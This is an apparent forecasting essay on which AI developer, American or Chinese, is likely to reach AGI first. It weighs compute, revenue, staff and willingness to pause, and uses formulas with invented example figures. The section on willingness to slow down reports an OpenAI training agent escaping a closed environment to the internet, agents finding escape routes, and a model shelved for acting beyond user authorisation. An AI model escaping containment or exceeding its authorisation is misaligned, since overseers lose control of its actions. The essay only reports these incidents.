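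Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, because they would weaken its competitors. Its claims about Chinese chips are nevertheless similar to Epoch AI's separate estimates. Its forecast of a longer American lead is harder to support. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that, under stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If a Chinese developer had an eleventh of the compute that an American company used for a model, and its own compute didn't grow, the time it needed to match that model would depend on how quickly the required compute fell:

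months to match = 12 × ln 11 / ln r

In this formula, r is the factor by which the compute needed to match the model falls each year. A lag of 12 months requires r to be 11, and a lag of 24 months requires it to be 3.3. These values nearly match the range of three- to tenfold a year that seems most defensible for progress at the frontier, and they are below the 16-fold median estimate for catch-up progress. Anthropic's forecast therefore implies that, without distillation, Chinese developers would catch up hardly any faster than frontier algorithms improve. But followers have advantages besides distillation, and Chinese developers' compute will keep growing. An American lead of about a year is plausible under strict controls, but a two-year lead would require nearly everything to turn out in America's favor.

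*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares the paper's overall reasoning to religious dogma and accuses Anthropic of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The paper's introduction warns of Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but American models are still slightly ahead in the detailed version of its worse scenario, which suggests that Anthropic did overstate its case.

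Jensen Huang of Nvidia has objected that selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American technology, while a ban encourages them to build their own. Huang has as much of a stake in this as Anthropic, since he wants to sell the chips. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls began. That weakens Huang's argument, but the controls may still have made Chinese companies more willing to buy Huawei's chips. The evidence about memory and manufacturing suggests that any such benefit to Huawei would matter more later in the 2030s than before 2031.

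### What could put a Chinese developer first

The most direct way for a Chinese developer to be first is a slowdown that applies only to American companies. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind, American companies stop all progress for a year, and the Chinese developer advances only half as fast once it has nobody to follow. It catches up after six months and is three months of American progress ahead when the pause ends. The American companies then overtake it in another six months. The Chinese developer would therefore reach AGI first only if AGI were less than six months of American progress away when the pause began. These figures are invented, but they show why an early pause would help China much less than a pause just before AGI.

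Theft of a training recipe or a model's weights could close the gap much faster, and Lifland and colleagues consider this a serious risk if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) soon. But theft alone would only let a Chinese developer match the American model. If the American company had eight times as much compute, it could still run about eight times as many copies of the same AI researcher and many more experiments. A Chinese developer with stolen weights would have its best chance of reaching AGI first if the American company then paused to check whether its model was safe.

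A breakthrough that needed little compute would make China's chip shortage less important. Even Anthropic describes Chinese AI researchers as world-class, and the shortage gives them a strong reason to look for efficient methods. But the largest algorithmic gains so far have depended on scale, and American companies could copy a published idea and run it on far more chips. To be first, a Chinese developer would have to keep its method secret or already be very close to AGI when it discovered the method.

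A long timeline would help China more reliably. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, which could partly make up for its less advanced manufacturing. Neither change is likely to close the gap by 2031, and Nvidia's chips will keep improving too. If AGI arrived around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects, China would have another two decades to build its own chip industry, and today's export controls would be a poor guide to who would be first.

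## What each company brings to the race

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so the first developer to reach AGI will probably be one of five American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The chips, money and researchers they have in 2029 or 2031 will matter much more than the models they sell today. Each company will also have to decide whether to develop AI as fast as it can.

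### Compute in use

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each of the five used at the end of 2025, for research and customers together.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own |
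| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's own, with some rented |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the electrical power OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second method, based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Google's figure is much less certain because Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips among DeepMind and its other businesses. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is nearly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

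The figure for Anthropic's capacity comes largely from OpenAI, a competitor. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW and its own at 1.9 GW, and argued that Anthropic was short of compute (Quartz (2026)). OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest even less compute than the memo did. Anthropic may have got more compute for its money by using cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

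Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute grew about 5.7-fold during 2025, while OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If it spends $14 billion in the fourth quarter, its total for 2026 will be about $33 billion, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend. If Anthropic's spending then grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, OpenAI would still spend more in 2027 ($150 billion against $132 billion), but Anthropic would overtake it in 2028.

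By then each company would be spending about half a trillion dollars a year, so at least one of these growth rates will probably fall before Anthropic catches up. OpenAI projected much lower compute spending, $121 billion by 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that the April memo also gave a target of 30 GW by 2030. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, it needs to grow only 36% a year to reach that target. OpenAI's plans therefore imply slower growth after 2027, and a competitor that kept growing faster could pass it.

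### Research or customers

Compute used to serve customers isn't available for research. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, while Anthropic put more into research. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, or 60% and 40%. If those shares applied to the December estimates, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and Anthropic had about 720,000. OpenAI would then have had about 20% more research compute than Anthropic, compared with nearly 50% more total compute.

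Anthropic's research share has probably fallen since. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026)). More efficient models or wider profit margins could explain part of that difference, but serving new customers probably also took chips that could have gone to research.

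Google and Meta have to divide their chips among more uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside companies and business users of Gemini. DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. Meta uses recommender systems to pick posts and advertisements. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates suggest that Meta split its compute about evenly between these systems and frontier AI in mid-2025.

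A company that expects AI to take over its research soon has good reason to move chips from serving customers to research. That would be dangerous for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rely on sales to those customers to persuade investors to pay for the next data centre. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could give up AI sales for a year or two and still pay their bills.

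### Owned and rented chips

Google's strongest asset is its own chip, the TPU. At the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, and almost 4 million of them were TPUs (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). About 4 million of the total were probably already running, and DeepMind used some 40% of those. If Google had given DeepMind 60% of the running compute, DeepMind would have had 2.4 million H100 equivalents, nearly 40% more than OpenAI. Meta could also have passed OpenAI, but only by giving most of its own chips to frontier AI.

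Google has promised much of its computing capacity to other companies, including its competitors. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. OpenAI and Meta have also signed cloud contracts with Google. Google cannot simply take back the chips it has promised, but it can keep more of its new ones for DeepMind.

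OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Renting has let them grow faster than building everything themselves would have, but it makes them depend on companies with other interests. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and invest in it, and they and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own customers and compete with Anthropic. When a contract ends, such a supplier may decide to keep the chips for its own use. This matters little for 2027, since most of that year's capacity is already under contract, but considerably more for 2031.

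xAI has gone the other way. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. In 2026 it began renting that compute out. Anthropic agreed to take the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was about half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025. Perhaps xAI couldn't make good use of those chips, or perhaps it wanted the money more. Either would be odd for a company that thought it was about to reach AGI. But Colossus 2 has grown a great deal since then, so xAI may still have more compute for itself than it had before the deal.

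### Revenue and access to capital

Anthropic published its accounts in October before listing on the stock market, so outsiders know more about its finances than about OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, and made an operating loss of $567 million (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. The share sale in November should bring it another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a group of companies that includes Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia put in $26 billion more. Together these amounts come to about $237 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since September.

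Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months. The company has more than three times that amount in cash, so a shortage of money is unlikely to limit it in 2027.

The other $826 billion is harder to judge. If it falls due evenly over the six years to 2033 (an assumption, though some of the contracts run that long), Anthropic will owe about $138 billion a year, twice its present annual revenue. Given how fast Anthropic has grown, its revenue might reach $138 billion in a year, but the company warns in its filing that its growth rate "may not be sustainable". The contracts secure chips for 2029 if sales keep rising, but if sales stall, Anthropic could have to sell capacity, move chips from research to paying customers or ask its suppliers to rescue it.

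OpenAI has not published accounts. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, with Anthropic close behind OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing until 2027. If investors lose enthusiasm for AI before then, OpenAI will be at a disadvantage, because Anthropic will already have raised its money.

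Google, Meta and xAI's parent SpaceX all have other businesses, and SpaceX also raised $85.7 billion from a share sale in June. Last quarter's results showed that Google and Meta have much less spare cash than before, but they could still fund research through a bad year for AI sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to. The difference is small in good years, but a forecast for 2031 has to allow for at least one bad year.

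Google would also profit if Anthropic reached AGI first, because its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. That could make Google's management a little less determined to move chips from Anthropic to DeepMind, although nobody outside the company knows how it weighs the two.

### Research staff

Epoch AI's staff counts, which come mostly from press reports, imply that OpenAI's workforce has been growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold. Market research firms count roughly twice as many people at OpenAI as Epoch does. Both kinds of count cover all employees, so hiring salespeople can look like an increase in research strength.

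A few people with rare experience may matter more than the totals. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them. The following year Meta's models improved more than those of any other American developer, though they had the most catching up to do. Money can evidently bring a company close to the lead, but it is still unknown whether it can put one ahead.

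Anthropic's employees have become rich, and some may leave to start companies or stop working once they can sell all their shares. They could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading, and most can sell the rest within 180 days, by about mid-May 2027. The co-founders have to wait up to a year. OpenAI lost people for another reason in October, when it dismissed three safety researchers. Zvi complains that it didn't give a good explanation.

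Hiring from abroad has also become harder for everyone. International Business Times mentions a $100,000 US government fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, and says Microsoft and others have suspended green-card filings. These changes hurt companies that recruit mainly abroad, but they don't clearly favour any of the five.

Headcount will become less useful to forecasters each year if AI takes over more of the work. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. Once agents do most of the research, a company's chips will matter more than its headcount.

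### Willingness to slow down

OpenAI has stopped training twice. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got onto the internet from what should have been a closed environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

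During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI patched these and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). That restriction may slow OpenAI more than the pause did, since agents that cannot browse have fewer realistic tasks to practise on.

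The 11 days had little direct effect, since a competitor improving at the frontier's usual rate would gain less than half an ECI point in that time. The effect on customers was larger. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. Because of that rating, OpenAI released it with more monitoring and stricter filters.

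Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. In September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators with employee-level access, common safety standards and international coordination on speed. Sam Altman promised the evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. None of these replies included a limit on how quickly a company may improve its models or a trigger for a pause. Some critics nevertheless called the understanding between the companies a cartel.

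All four companies released new products in October, and OpenAI and Anthropic launched stronger flagship models in November. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic's ownership structure makes this more believable than most such promises. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot force the company to speed up.

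The $895 billion of commitments gives Anthropic a reason to speed up, even if no shareholder can give it one. Pausing training would not necessarily hurt its income, because demand for tokens is so high that it could rent the idle research chips to customers. Holding back a finished model is more expensive, especially if a competitor releases an equally good one. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give the industry "even an extra year or two" (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic could not delay by a year on its own and stay in front, since the leading companies are at most a few months apart. Its published timeline puts AI that substantially improves itself in early 2027, so the promise may face its first serious test within months.

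On this evidence, all the companies will stop briefly after an accident, but none has yet accepted a long delay that its competitors did not share. A three-month pause by one company could easily change the order of the race, though a pause of a few days would not.

### The case for and against each company

OpenAI had the most compute at the end of 2025, by the central estimates, and has spent far more time at the top of the ECI than anyone else. It also seems to get more from each chip. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% at a twentieth of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. If OpenAI's own comparison holds for research tasks too, the company could run many more AI researchers on the same hardware. However, OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips and has no older business to fund it. It has also had to stop twice because it could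 not contain its models, and more capable models will be harder to contain.

The argument for Anthropic is that it is moving fast. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The company's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, and it now has more than $200 billion to spend. If the speedup continues, Anthropic will be hard to catch. But METR examined no other developer so closely, and OpenAI may have sped up just as much. Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors, and it has made the most explicit promise of the five companies to slow down.

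The case for Google getting there first depends on AGI arriving late. Google designs its own chips, owns more chips than anyone else, and can fund research from other income, but it has struggled to turn those resources into the best model. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind the top two in programming by AI agents, the skill that matters most for automating research, though "definitely not out of the race". Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, was a good deal stronger. If AI begins to speed up its own research before Google catches up in that skill, Google's quarter of the world's compute may not help it in time.

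Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and Zuckerberg has promised his AI researchers as much compute as anyone in the industry has. Meta doesn't have to share those chips with cloud customers, but its advertising systems need many of them. It has never held the top ECI score. Muse Wonder, released in October, had excellent benchmark results, although Zvi was suspicious of how Meta presented them.

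xAI's best argument is construction. It built the largest known AI data centre, it belongs to a company with a great deal of new capital, and it could take back its rented chips as the contracts end. It also had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025, made the smallest gain in model scores among those rated the year before, and has become a supplier to Anthropic and Google. It would need a long timeline and a change of direction.

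### Joining the date and the winner

These arguments favour different companies at different dates, so a forecaster can't pick a winner without saying when. The chance that company i is first is a sum over years t:

P(i is first) = Σ P(AGI arrives in t) × P(i leads in t, given that AGI arrives in t)

If AGI arrives in 2027, it will probably be because AI took over much of AI research, so companies whose research is already the most automated should have a higher chance of leading in that case. A forecast of who will top the rankings in 2027 doesn't take this into account.

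The next table shows an example in which every number is invented. In the early forecast, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, 30% in 2029 and 10% in 2031. In the late forecast, the chances for the same years are 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Developer | Leads if AGI comes in 2027 | Leads if in 2029 | Leads if in 2031 | First, early forecast | First, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 30% | 18% | 35% | 24% |
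| OpenAI | 35% | 30% | 24% | 32% | 27% |
| Google | 15% | 24% | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| xAI | 3% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Anyone else | 3% | 6% | 7% | 4% | 6% |

For Anthropic, the early forecast gives 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 18, or about 35%. The late one gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.6 × 18, or about 24%. Google moves from third place in the early forecast to first in the late one, although both use the same assessment of each company.

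Google's advantage in later years comes from the invented chances of leading, not from the formula. Those chances assume that a research lead fades while the ability to pay for chips and power lasts. The assumption is reasonable, since ideas leak and followers spend less to catch up, but it could fail. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue keeps multiplying, they may be the richest companies in the table by 2031, and their chances would then hold steady or rise. A reader who expects that can enter larger numbers for them in the 2031 column.

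The table also shows how a pause could change who wins. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Anthropic pauses alone in 2027, and that pausing would cut its chance of leading that year from 40% to 10%. Its chance for 2027 then drops to 31% (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10). In the early forecast, Anthropic's overall chance of being first falls from 35% to 29%, and OpenAI becomes the favourite even if its own chance doesn't rise. In the late forecast, Anthropic's overall chance falls by less than one percentage point.

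A slowdown shared by all the companies would instead change their chances by delaying AGI. If it turned the early forecast into the late one and data-centre construction continued as before, Google's chance of being first would rise from 20% to 30% without any improvement in its research. Google could therefore gain from the agreement that Anthropic's Amodei proposed, while Anthropic would lose its place as favourite.
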